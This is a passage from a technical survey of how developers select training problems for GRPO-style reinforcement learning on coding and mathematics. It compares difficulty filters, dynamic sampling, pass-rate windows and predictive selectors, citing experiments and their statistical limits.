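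The training procedure may also have favoured the low targets. It generated 25% more groups than it needed and left zero-variance groups out of the update, so some of the hard-problem groups in which every attempt failed used rollouts without taking up space in the batch.

### When the formula does not apply

The formula assumes a binary reward. With partial credit, a group can produce an update even when p is zero.

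It also assumes independent rollouts. Ordinary sampling satisfies this, since the policy makes each attempt from the same starting point without seeing the others. Some methods instead generate one opening and continue it in several ways. Suppose half of the openings for a problem always lead to a correct program and the other half never do. The pass rate is 50%, but if all eight rollouts in a group share an opening, they either all pass or all fail.

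A zero-variance group can still affect training if the objective includes more than the reward comparison. For example, the original GRPO penalty for drifting away from a reference model still applies when all of a group's advantages are zero. Some early runs in Singh, Chen and colleagues' *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) also gave shorter correct answers more credit than longer ones, so a group of eight correct answers of different lengths could still change the policy.

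Finally, the tests must be right, because a developer who looks only for mixed groups will also keep problems whose mixed results come from test errors. Suppose the policy cannot solve a problem at all, but each wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing. About 34% of groups of eight are then mixed, and every reward in them goes to a wrong program, usually with an advantage of +2.65. If the policy always solves a problem but a slow machine randomly rejects 5% of its programs, 34% of groups are again mixed, and most of them give a single correct program an advantage of −2.65.

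### When more mixed groups improve training

Singh and colleagues tested whether choosing problems that produce more mixed groups always helps, as it would if mixed groups were all that mattered. They compared ways of choosing problems on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in a paper mainly about rewards for intermediate steps. All the training problems were mathematics questions with numeric answers.

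At each step, their filter took 24 candidate problems and used the model's internal state to predict the policy's chance of solving each one. It kept the six with predictions closest to 50%, added two at random, and drew eight rollouts per selected problem. The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO after both had generated the same number of tokens. They scored every run on 200 held-out problems and used up to 60 pairs of runs for one model because they expected small differences.

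In every setting at the usual learning rate, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy rose only in some settings, and these were not the ones where the share of mixed groups rose most. The average difficulty of the candidates was a better guide. Accuracy rose significantly in four of the five settings where the policy was expected to fail more often than succeed, and in none of the seven others. The table shows six of the twelve settings. The levels are the difficulty levels of the training problems, from 1 to 5, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

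| Model and problem levels | Average predicted success | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, level 5 | 39% | +1.1 [0.2, 2.0] |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, levels 3–5 | 40% | +0.8 [0.4, 1.1] |
| Qwen3-0.6B, levels 3–5 | 42% | +1.7 [1.2, 2.1] |
| Llama-3.2-1B, levels 3–5 | 42% | +0.4 [−0.1, 1.0] |
| Llama-3.2-3B, levels 3–5 | 68% | −0.4 [−1.0, 0.2] |
| Qwen3-0.6B, levels 1–2 | 79% | −0.5 [−1.1, 0.0] |

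Singh and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the filter shifts training towards easier or harder problems. Choosing the candidates with pass rates nearest 50% selects easier problems when most candidates are too hard, and harder ones when most are easy. Both shifts produce more mixed groups, but only the shift towards easier problems raised accuracy.

The researchers formed this explanation after seeing results from five of the settings, so they wrote down six further predictions before testing them. Five were correct, but four of those predicted no gain, which was the more common result anyway. The sixth wrongly predicted a gain for the smaller Llama model. The strongest evidence comes from two tests that kept the model and the problems the same and changed only the filter's target, from 50% to 25%. This lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 1.0 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and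 the advantage over ordinary GRPO disappeared on both.

A group must therefore be mixed to give a reward signal, but a mixed group does not guarantee useful learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, a target pass rate of 85% raised accuracy by 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO, at least as much as a 50% target did, even though the formula gives a mixed group of eight only 73% of the time at 85%, compared with 99% at 50%.

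Sha and colleagues also found that reducing the number of zero-variance groups does not necessarily improve the model. They compared a selector that started with difficulty estimates from a smaller model against one that started without them, using sixteen runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for each. The estimates cut the share of zero-variance groups in the first ten steps by 55%. Final accuracy was 0.7 points higher with the estimates, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 3.5.

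The two experiments with different targets gave conflicting results on which side of 50% is better. Lower targets worked well for the 7-billion-parameter model of Okonkwo and colleagues but badly for the small models of Singh and colleagues. This may be partly because Singh and colleagues left zero-variance groups in the batch, so each hard problem that the policy failed took the place of one it could have learned from. The models and training problems also differed, and neither experiment used coding problems.

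Where the filter of Singh and colleagues helped, it mostly sped up learning. Training with it reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO with 78% of the tokens on both Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, a lead that could be due to chance. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on that model matched the filter's accuracy without choosing problems.

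## Measuring difficulty and choosing cut-offs before training

Many developers estimate each problem's difficulty once, before training, and drop problems that look too easy or too hard for the policy, a step called offline filtering. Contest ratings require no compute, but they reflect how hard people found a problem. Running trial rollouts with the policy measures its pass rate directly, but this takes compute and the results are noisy. Developers also use rollouts from other models, or ask a language model to judge a problem's difficulty from its statement.

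### Contest ratings

As *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains, a contestant with the same Codeforces rating as a problem has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

A developer could test the policy on a few hundred rated problems, estimate its rating r from the results, and use the formula to predict its pass rate on thousands of others. *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses this kind of formula to estimate models' ratings and compare them with people's.

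For a policy rated 1,600, the formula predicts a pass rate of 91% on problems rated 1,200, 9% on problems rated 2,000 and 1% on problems rated 2,400. With groups of eight, at least half the groups are mixed when the pass rate is between 8.3% and 91.7%. The useful problems would therefore be within about 420 points of the policy's rating.

This range moves as the policy improves. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then on code, raising its Codeforces rating from 1,481 to 2,024. According to the formula, the useful problems were rated about 1,060 to 1,900 before this training and 1,610 to 2,440 after it, so only about a third of the original range was still useful.

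Human difficulty ratings predict only roughly how well a model will do on a problem. *Kattis vs. ChatGPT* (2023) found a correlation of −0.48 between the difficulty of problems on the contest site Kattis and ChatGPT's accepted solutions, so difficulty accounts for about a quarter of the variation. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), GPT-4's pass rate fell as Codeforces difficulty rose, both for problems from before its training cutoff and for later ones. GPT-4 did better on the older problems that had a larger presence on GitHub, but GitHub presence made no difference for the later ones. A problem that people found hard may therefore be easy for a model if the solution appeared many times in its pretraining data.

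Weak tests can also hide the effect of difficulty. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that its models' solve rates dropped quickly as difficulty ratings rose, but were unexpectedly high for some of the hardest groups of problems. The paper attributes the high rates to the small size of those groups and to tests that accepted slow programs.

Coarse labels are less useful than ratings. *PerfArena* (2026) tested models on 33 LeetCode problems at each of three levels, in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 100% of the Easy problems and 99% of the Hard ones, so the labels barely separate problems for the strongest models. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 99% on Easy problems to 73% on Hard ones. It passed 24% of its attempts at number theory problems. This suggests that topic can matter as much as level, though the set had only three such problems.

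Even a label based on ratings can cover a wide range of difficulty. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) labels Codeforces problems rated 1,901 to 3,500 as hard. For a policy rated 1,600, the formula predicts a pass rate of 15% at the bottom of that range and about 0.002% at the top. A developer who dropped every problem labeled hard would lose some that the policy could learn from.

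*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) suggests that contest ratings may already be good enough for planning some training runs on code, and that this partly explains why research on estimating difficulty has concentrated on mathematics. But a merged training set usually includes problems from sites with different rating scales, and some problems with no rating.

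### Pass rates from trial rollouts

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering problems by the pass rate of the model being trained. Before training, each model attempted every coding problem eight times, and the developers dropped the problems it solved either never or all eight times. The 7-billion-parameter model never solved 28% of the problems and always solved 24%, which left 48%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 17.1% and 45.4%, which left 37.6%. At least 21% of the problems were therefore too easy for the larger model by this test but not for the smaller one.

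Some developers estimate difficulty from other models' existing attempts. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) filtered one collection of coding problems using the CodeLlama results that came with it, and another using results from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. This left 14,632 problems. Reusing results saves compute, but the paper trained a diffusion language model, which generates text differently from those three models and may fail on different problems.

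The table shows filters from four recipes for contest problems and similar coding exercises:

| Recipe | Model making the attempts | Attempts per problem | Problems dropped | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B and 14B) | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0 of 8 solved | 8,520 |
| Nemotron-Cascade (8B and 14B) | AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8 | 8 of 8 solved | |
| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 0 of 8 solved | 9,800 |
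| Rufus-Air (106B) | GPT-OSS-120B | one or more | none solved | |
| | Policy | 4 | 4 of 4 solved | 29,405 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | Policy | 8 | 0 or 8 of 8 solved | 48% |
| Skywork-OR1 (32B) | Policy | 8 | 0 or 8 of 8 solved | 37.6% |

The number of problems left after filtering also depends on each recipe's starting set of problems and its other filters, so it is not a measure of how strict the difficulty filter was.

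Other recipes set the upper cut-off well below a 100% pass rate. *Orchard* (2026), which trains models to repair real software, keeps a task only if its starting model succeeds in one to four of eight attempts. For mathematics, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dropped problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in at least 12 of 16 attempts.

Chen and colleagues compared several upper limits in the AceReason-Nemotron project, using mathematics problems. Partway through training their 7-billion-parameter model, they had it attempt each problem 16 times, then continued training on different subsets of the problems. Before this stage, the model scored 62.2% on AIME 2024 and 50.2% on AIME 2025.

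| Problems kept | Number | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49,000 | 63.3 | 51.1 |
| Solved at most 14 times in 16 | 10,000 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| Solved at most 10 times | 4,600 | 65.3 | 51.9 |
| Solved at most 6 times | 2,200 | 65.9 | 52.5 |

The smallest set gave the best scores. The model had solved about 80% of the original problems at least 15 times, so most groups in the unfiltered run probably gave little or no training signal. Chen and colleagues put the standard error of such an AIME 2024 score at about 0.7 points. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the 2.6-point gap between the first and last rows, but it could easily explain the 0.6-point gap between the last two. The experiment is stronger evidence for removing the easiest problems than for any particular cut-off.

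### Why the two cuts often use different models

Developers drop the easiest problems because the policy has little left to learn from them, so this cut-off should depend on the policy's own pass rate. DeepSeek-R1 might solve a pair-counting problem in all eight attempts while a 7-billion-parameter policy solves it in only two of eight. Filtering by DeepSeek-R1's pass rate would then remove a problem that the smaller policy could still learn from.

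The lower cut mainly removes problems that no program can pass, for instance because a test has the wrong expected output. Eight failures by a weak policy are poor evidence that a problem is impossible, since it may only be hard. A solvability screen uses a stronger model, because one success shows that at least one program can pass.

*Magistral* (2025) filtered mathematics problems in two stages, with 16 attempts per problem. It reports that the first model alone would probably have discarded many hard but valid problems as unsolvable, so it trained a stronger model with reinforcement learning and used that for the second stage. It also removed problems where the model's attempts consistently agreed on an answer different from the stored one, because the stored answer was then more likely to be wrong.

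Developers disagree about whether to keep a problem that a stronger model can solve but the policy has not yet solved. Chang and colleagues kept such problems when they trained Rufus-Air on code, because later rollouts might succeed, but dropped them in the earlier training stage on mathematics, science and puzzles. Group size may explain part of the difference, since they used 64 rollouts per problem for code and 16 in the earlier stage. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, it has an 81% chance of failing all four trial attempts. A group of 64 rollouts on that problem still has a 96% chance of including both successes and failures, compared with 56% for a group of 16.

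A stronger model's pass rate can also indicate how hard a problem is for smaller models. Chen and colleagues scored each coding problem by how many of DeepSeek-R1's eight attempts failed. The first stage of training on code used only problems with up to five failures for their 7-billion-parameter model and up to seven for their 14-billion-parameter model.

The filtering models in Nemotron-Cascade matched the policies less well. The 7-billion-parameter model that identified easy problems scored 51.8% on a set of LiveCodeBench problems, while the two policies scored about 71% and 75% just before training on code. Many problems that this model sometimes failed were probably already too easy for the policies. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which identified unsolvable problems, scored 74.8%, about the same as the larger policy, so it may have failed some problems that this policy could sometimes solve. However,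 Wang and colleagues could filter the problems once and use the same set for both policies.

A solvability screen is also poor at finding tests that accept wrong programs. If each wrong program has an independent 10% chance of passing, a screen of eight attempts still keeps a problem that nobody can solve 57% of the time, and more attempts raise that percentage.

### How often a small screen is wrong

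With only a few trial rollouts, chance decides the fate of many problems. The table gives the probability that every attempt succeeds:

| True pass rate | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

The Rufus-Air filter would drop a problem with an 80% pass rate 41% of the time, although 64 rollouts on it would almost always include both passes and failures. Similarly, a problem with a 10% pass rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and even one with a 31% pass rate does so about 5% of the time.

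More attempts help most on problems where the first few all succeed or all fail. A developer could make four attempts at every problem, then 12 more only where all four had the same result. The chance of dropping a problem with an 80% pass rate as too easy would fall from 41% to 3%. Only about one in eight problems with a 50% pass rate would need the extra attempts.

A limit in the middle of the range also misclassifies many problems, but these mistakes matter less. *Orchard* keeps tasks with at most four successes in eight attempts. Under this rule, a task with a true pass rate of 60% has a 41% chance of being kept, and one with a true pass rate of 40% has a 17% chance of being dropped. In groups of eight, either task produces both successes and failures about 98% of the time, so which one the developer keeps makes little difference to training.

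### Whether a second measurement gives the same labels

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied how much these errors change which problems are counted as hard. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 1,023 mathematics problems and called a problem hard if the model's measured pass rate was at most 10%. They compared the sets of hard problems from two separate measurements by Jaccard similarity.

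They estimated how the true pass rates were distributed from 128 rollouts per problem, and used the binomial distribution to predict the agreement for other numbers of rollouts:

| Rollouts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | about 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the data. With eight rollouts, one success gives a measured pass rate of 12.5%, so a problem counts as hard only if all eight fail. The first row therefore describes the same "0 of 8" rule that several recipes use to drop problems. An agreement of 0.63 means that two sets of equal size share about 77% of their problems. The score is lower than that percentage because it counts mismatches from both sets.

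Chakma and colleagues recorded predictions of 0.81 agreement for 40 rollouts and 0.84 for 64 before measuring it, and the measured values were 0.85 and 0.87. Both results were within the intervals they had set but above the predictions, so the prediction model may slightly overestimate how many rollouts a developer needs. The numbers depend on how many problems have pass rates near the limit, and could be quite different for contest problems and a larger model.

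Most of the disagreement between separately trained copies of the model came from the limited number of rollouts. With 32 rollouts per problem, agreement was 0.80 between two measurements of the same model and 0.75 between measurements of separate copies. Measuring the same model twice therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as measuring separate copies.

Chakma and colleagues also compared two ways to combine 128 rollouts. Applying the 10% limit once to all of them gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and labelling a problem hard only if it met the limit in every block, gave 0.79. A developer who screens problems in several rounds should therefore pool the rollouts from all rounds and apply the limit once.

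### When labelling errors matter

Chakma and colleagues found little sign that unstable labels hurt training. They filtered the training problems using two similar definitions of a hard set and did five training runs with each. One definition removed about 5% of the usable training signal and the other about 28%, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size reliably, so the labels may still have had some effect.

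Random errors tend to do little harm when the developer has plenty of problems. If the filter drops a useful graph problem by chance, similar ones will probably remain, and an easy problem kept by mistake wastes only the rollouts spent on it. The errors matter more when useful problems are scarce. If a collection has only 50 problems with a pass rate near 10%, dropping those with no successes in eight attempts would remove about 21 of them. Researchers also need more reliable labels when they study particular problems, as in the dispute over whether some problems are unlearnable.

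Errors that affect one kind of problem do not average out. If the trial rollouts had a much shorter response limit than training, the filter could repeatedly remove problems that need long reasoning. Chakma and colleagues tested this by raising the limit for their measurements from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. This changed the set of hard problems no more than repeating the measurement at the same limit did. But only about 10% of the responses had reached the shorter limit, and contest problems often need much longer responses.

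Accurate difficulty labels soon require more rollouts than training does. Running four trial rollouts on each of the 29,405 problems left in the Rufus-Air set takes about 118,000 rollouts, not counting those for the problems that Chang and colleagues dropped. They generated about 229,000 rollouts in the 33 steps of training on code that led to their chosen model. With 242 trial rollouts per problem, the screen would need about 7.1 million, or 31 times as many as training. Those 33 steps used only about 12% of the problems, so most of the trial rollouts went to problems that were never used in training. Repeating the filter during training can avoid some of this waste.

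### Judging difficulty from the problem statement

A language model can rate a problem's difficulty without trying to solve it, which takes far fewer tokens than a set of rollouts, but the ratings may be inaccurate. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o's labels matched LeetCode's on only 37.75% of 1,825 problems, not much better than guessing among Easy, Medium and Hard. A simpler model trained on features of the problems reached 86%. GPT-4o also wrote Hard problems of its own and then rated nearly all of them Medium.

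Models' internal activations seem to contain more information about difficulty than their answers do. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear predictors of difficulty on these activations. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human difficulty ratings on Codeforces, but only 0.58 with difficulty scores for school mathematics problems, which came from other models' attempts. The second correlation may be lower because those scores were noisy, or because models represent what people find hard better than what other models find hard.

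*Scaling Data Difficulty* uses GPT-4o's difficulty ratings to select problems for its training set, MicroCoder, but adjusts the cut-offs to match a model's actual results. It calls the three steps predict, calibrate and select.

GPT-4o predicts a problem's difficulty by rating it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The score is a weighted average of algorithmic thinking (45%), implementation difficulty (35%), a dimension abbreviated as OD (10%), difficulty of understanding the problem (5%) and breadth of knowledge required (5%). In the paper's example, a problem about manipulating a grid gets 3 for algorithmic thinking, implementation and OD, 4 for understanding and 2 for knowledge, so its weighted score is 1.35 + 1.05 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.0. Two repeat assessments give 3.0 and 3.1, and the average of the three scores, 3.03, puts the problem among the hardest 30%.

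To calibrate the scores, the developers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt each problem in a sample from LiveCodeBench four times. They then chose cut-offs that gave about the same shares of easy, medium and hard problems as the model's results did. Problems scoring below 2.5 counted as easy, those from 2.5 to 2.75 as medium, and the rest as hard. An individual problem may still fall into a different category by score than by the model's results. The medium range is also only 0.25 wide, and changing one of the three ratings for algorithmic thinking by one point moves the average by 0.15.

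The last step drops every problem that scores below 2.5. On LiveCodeBench, this removed 30% of the problems, including more than 65% of the easy ones. Since easy problems made up 40% to 45% of the set, roughly nine in ten of those removed were easy for the model. GPT-4o's scores therefore seem good enough to find many of the easiest problems, even if they are unreliable for the rest. This result may be somewhat optimistic because the developers chose the cut-off using the same benchmark.

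They then trained models on MicroCoder and on other sets with the same settings, using GRPO or DAPO, and tested them on recent problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts. The 1.7-billion-parameter models used only part of each set:

| Model and method | DeepCoder set | Best other set | MicroCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 19.3 | 19.9 (OlympicCoder) | 20.9 |
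| 1.7B, DAPO | 19.7 | 19.6 (OlympicCoder) | 22.0 |
| 4B, GRPO | 33.9 | 33.6 (APPS) | 35.9 |
| 4B, DAPO | 36.3 | 37.1 (KodCode) | 40.7 |
| 8B, DAPO | 34.4 | 33.6 (CodeContests) | 36.6 |
| 14B, DAPO | 39.7 | 37.4 (APPS) | 42.3 |

MicroCoder gave the highest score in every row. With the 4-billion-parameter model and DAPO, its lead over the DeepCoder set was 2.9 points on easy problems, 9.1 on medium ones and 2.2 on hard ones. From the smallest model to the largest, its lead over the DeepCoder set with DAPO was 2.3, 4.4, 2.2 and 2.6 points, which does not match the paper's claim that MicroCoder's advantage grows with model size.

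These results do not isolate the difficulty filter, because MicroCoder also has newer problems, different sources and more tests in its privately collected part. The paper itself attributes much of the advantage to recent, challenging problems. The developers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO on two existing sets, before and after filtering them:

| Training set | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
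|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympicCoder | 84.9 | 27.9 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| OlympicCoder, filtered | 81.4 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 33.1 |
| KodCode | 80.8 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 29.7 |
| KodCode, filtered | 81.4 | 29.3 | 5.9 | 31.4 |

Filtering raised the overall score by 1.7 points in both cases. The percentages imply a test set of about 175 problems, so this means three more were solved. A gain this small could be due to chance, although seeing it with both sets makes it somewhat more convincing. The developers do not report a run with the same number of problems removed at random, which would have shown whether the choice of problems mattered. They also used LiveCodeBench both to set the filter's limits and to test the trained models. Two score limits can reveal very little about individual test problems, but they may have matched the training set to the benchmark's range of difficulty.

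## Reselecting problems while the model trains

A filter that runs only once, before training, uses pass rates that go out of date as the policy improves. When Reflection began reinforcement learning on Beam, the model reliably solved about 10% of the contest problems in the training set, and by the end it reliably solved about 70%. At the start, a random batch of 64 of these problems would have included about 6 that were too easy. At the end, it would have included about 45.

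A developer can repeat the offline filter partway through training, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared upper limits. But the policy keeps changing between repeats, so the difficulty estimates still lag behind it, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Each repeat also requires rollouts on the whole problem set. An online filter selects problems throughout training, usually using results that training produces anyway.

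### Dynamic sampling

The best-known online filter is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) describes along with several other changes to GRPO. In each step, the trainer draws a batch of problems, generates a group of rollouts for each one and runs the verifier. It discards every zero-variance group and puts the rest in a buffer. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the update needs, the trainer repeats the process with more problems. Once the buffer is full, the trainer calculates the advantages and updates the policy.

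Without this filter, fewer groups contribute to each update as the policy learns to solve more problems on every attempt, which makes the updates noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups constant by varying the number of rollouts.

If a share u of the groups is mixed, filling N places takes N/u groups on average. The *DAPO* experiments used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 useful rollouts per step. The table combines these numbers with different shares of solved problems, including Beam's 10% and 70%. It assumes every reliably solved problem gives a zero-variance group and every other problem gives a mixed one.

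| Problems reliably solved | Groups generated | Rollouts generated | Rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 569 | 9,100 | 900 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 16,400 | 8,200 |
| 70% | 1,707 | 27,300 | 19,100 |

An update at the end of training would need three times as many rollouts as one at the start. Problems that the policy always fails would increase that number further.

Real runs also discard some useful rollouts, because the last refill often produces more mixed groups than the update needs. Sha and colleagues measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Over 60 steps, dynamic sampling generated an average of 8,256 rollouts per run and used 3,840. Of the 4,416 it discarded, 3,325 came from zero-variance groups and 1,091 from surplus mixed groups.

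According to *DAPO*, the extra rollouts need not slow training. If every rollout has to finish before the update, a few very long ones take up most of the time, and the extra rollouts can run alongside them on processors that would otherwise be idle. This requires spare capacity, and extra rollouts that start only after the first batch has finished may also include very long ones.

DAPO trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, adding its changes one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any change. The gain might have been different if dynamic sampling had been added first. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so eight points amount to between two and three problems.

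*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite result on reasoning tasks. After accuracy peaked at around step 75, dynamic sampling held back further improvement. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones to compare. Dynamic sampling as described above cannot do this because it keeps or discards whole groups of responses, so either the implementation was different or something else held the model back.

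Another objection, from *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that dynamic sampling biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy ones seldom give mixed groups. But ordinary GRPO has the same bias, since the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have added nothing to the update. The bias comes from giving every problem the same number of rollouts, and *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder problems more. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) also varies the number, generating rollouts for each problem in small rounds and stopping after the first round that contains a success. This saves rollouts on easy problems, although a first round with only successes still gives no signal.

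### Narrower pass-rate windows

Dynamic sampling keeps every mixed group, even one with 15 successes in 16. Some developers keep only groups whose success rate falls within a narrower range. Chang and colleagues did this when they trained the 106-billion-parameter Rufus-Air model on mathematics, science and puzzles. Each step used 256 problems with 16 rollouts each. The selector oversampled by a factor of four, apparently to 1,024 problems, and kept groups with an average reward above 0 and at most 0.8. With rewards of 0 or 1, this means between 1 and 12 successes. Training on 256 of 1,024 problems would discard three quarters of the 16,384 rollouts. As the policy improves, problems it used to fail every time enter the range, so the selection becomes harder without a planned schedule.

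Chang and colleagues did not repeat the difficulty filter in their coding stage. The average training reward in that stage rose from 0.26 to 0.42 over 34 steps, so the policy was still failing most of its attempts at the end. Many groups could have had zero variance even with that average, but Rufus-Air seems to have been much further from exhausting its coding problems than Beam was.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, compared several windows on mathematics. They took the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned it on about 1,100 worked solutions, and then used GRPO with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Balanced windows are symmetrical around 50%, while skewed windows cut off only the easy or only the hard end. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

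| Filter | Pass rates kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 26.3 |
| Online, skewed | above 0% | 24.9 |
| | above 20% | 25.9 |
| | above 40% | 23.8 |
| | below 100% | 24.2 |
| | below 80% | 24.8 |
| | below 60% | 25.8 |
| Online, balanced | above 0%, below 100% | 27.3 |
| | 10–90% | 28.4 |
| | 20–80% | 29.8 |
| | 30–70% | 30.1 |
| | 40–60% | 29.9 |
| Offline, rated by the starting model | 20–80% | 26.3 |
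| Offline, rated by a 7B model | 20–80% | 28.4 |

Removing only the groups that always failed lowered the score by 1.4 points, and removing only those that always succeeded lowered it by 2.1, yet removing both raised it by 1.0. The drops from skewed filtering are odd, because replacing groups that carry no signal with groups that do should not make a model worse. Chance may explain much of this, since solving one more AIME problem raises the average by about 0.7 points. The researchers also rewarded correct format and language, so a group with equal correctness scores could still have affected the policy. The steady rise from 27.3 to about 30 as the balanced window narrowed is better evidence than any one comparison.

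With the same 20–80% window, the online filter beat both offline ones. The offline filter based on the starting model did no better than no filter. The one based on the 7-billion-parameter model may have done better because that model's ability lay between the policy's before and after training, so its difficulty ratings suited more of the run.

Bae and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 39.6 with ordinary GRPO, 39.9 with only zero-variance groups removed, and 41.8 with the 30–70% window. The paper's advertised 12% gain on one benchmark, AMC, is relative to the model before reinforcement learning. The gain over ordinary GRPO was 4.8 points.

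A narrow window requires more rollouts because it also rejects suitable problems by chance. With groups of 16 rollouts, the 40–60% window accepts only problems with 7, 8 or 9 successes. A problem with a pass rate of exactly 50% falls within that window 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the 30–70% window. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, training with the 40–60% window surpassed ordinary GRPO's best validation result in fewer than half as many updates. But Bae and colleagues warn that finding enough problems within such a window can take so many rollouts that training lasts longer overall.

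They also give a theoretical argument for aiming at 50%. It uses the distance between the starting policy and the best policy under a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the start:

$$D = \ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

Bae and colleagues claim that D is always at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. This is false at p = 0.5 when β = 0.1, where the formula gives 12.5 but D is only 4.3. D is larger at a pass rate of 10%, where it is 6.7. The support for balanced windows therefore comes only from the experiments, which covered mathematics and left coding to future work.

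### Predicting which groups will be mixed

Online filters based on completed groups generate rollouts before deciding whether to use them. A trainer could avoid much of this computation by predicting the pass rate first. Singh and colleagues' filter predicted it from the model's internal state. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* also scores problems before generating rollouts and keeps those with intermediate predictions.

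Each problem's own history is a simpler source of predictions. A method called GRESO uses a problem's past rewards to decide how often to skip it. GRESO saved little when Sha and colleagues tried it with their 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In the first ten steps, 41% of its groups had zero variance, compared with 38% when they chose problems at random. Ten steps of eight problems cover at most 80 of the 250 problems in their set, so GRESO had almost no history to use. By step 30, it had generated 701 rollouts in zero-variance groups, compared with 749 for random choice.

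A trainer can also use recent results to choose which problems to repeat. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores problems that the policy has just solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts. It draws up to three quarters of a later batch from this store, starting with the problems closest to 50%, and takes the rest from the full set. A problem can return only after ten steps, and at most 15 times. The current policy generates new rollouts each time, so the trainer never learns from outdated attempts.

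Baroian and Berger tested replay on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Replay reduced the number of zero-variance groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but ordinary training later caught up. They attribute this to settings that repeated problems too aggressively. They also warn that gains come easily with Qwen2.5-Math models and do not carry over to other model families. Sha and colleagues used one of those models, so their results may not carry over either.

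Sha and colleagues start from a smaller model's answers so that they don't have to wait for a history. In their method, *ThinkPrior*, a 3-billion-parameter model attempts each problem 16 times, and its success rate counts as about four observations of the policy. If the smaller model solved pair counting in 4 of 16 attempts, the record would start at one success and three failures. If the policy then solved it in 2 of 8 attempts, the record would become three successes and nine failures.

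The estimated pass rate is 25% in both cases, but the second estimate is more certain. The selector ranks problems by their chance of giving a mixed group, averaged over the pass rates consistent with the record. For groups of eight, this score is 0.72 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. A problem with a well-established pass rate of 25% therefore ranks above one with the same estimate that might be impossible.

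Combined with dynamic sampling, the method reduced the rollouts per run from 8,256 to 7,381 (10.6%), with the same average accuracy over three runs. These totals exclude the smaller model's 4,000 answers. A developer would have to use those answers in five runs before the method reduced the total number of responses, though a smaller model's answers also take less compute to generate.

A problem's current pass rate does not show whether it will still be useful later. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimate later usefulness with a short trial run, or probe. They train a copy of the model on 512 problems for six passes, then test every problem in the full set with four rollouts from the original model and four from the copy. A problem's score is the chance that a group contains both passing and failing rollouts at the copy's pass rate, multiplied by how much the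 chance that every rollout fails drops from the original model to the copy.

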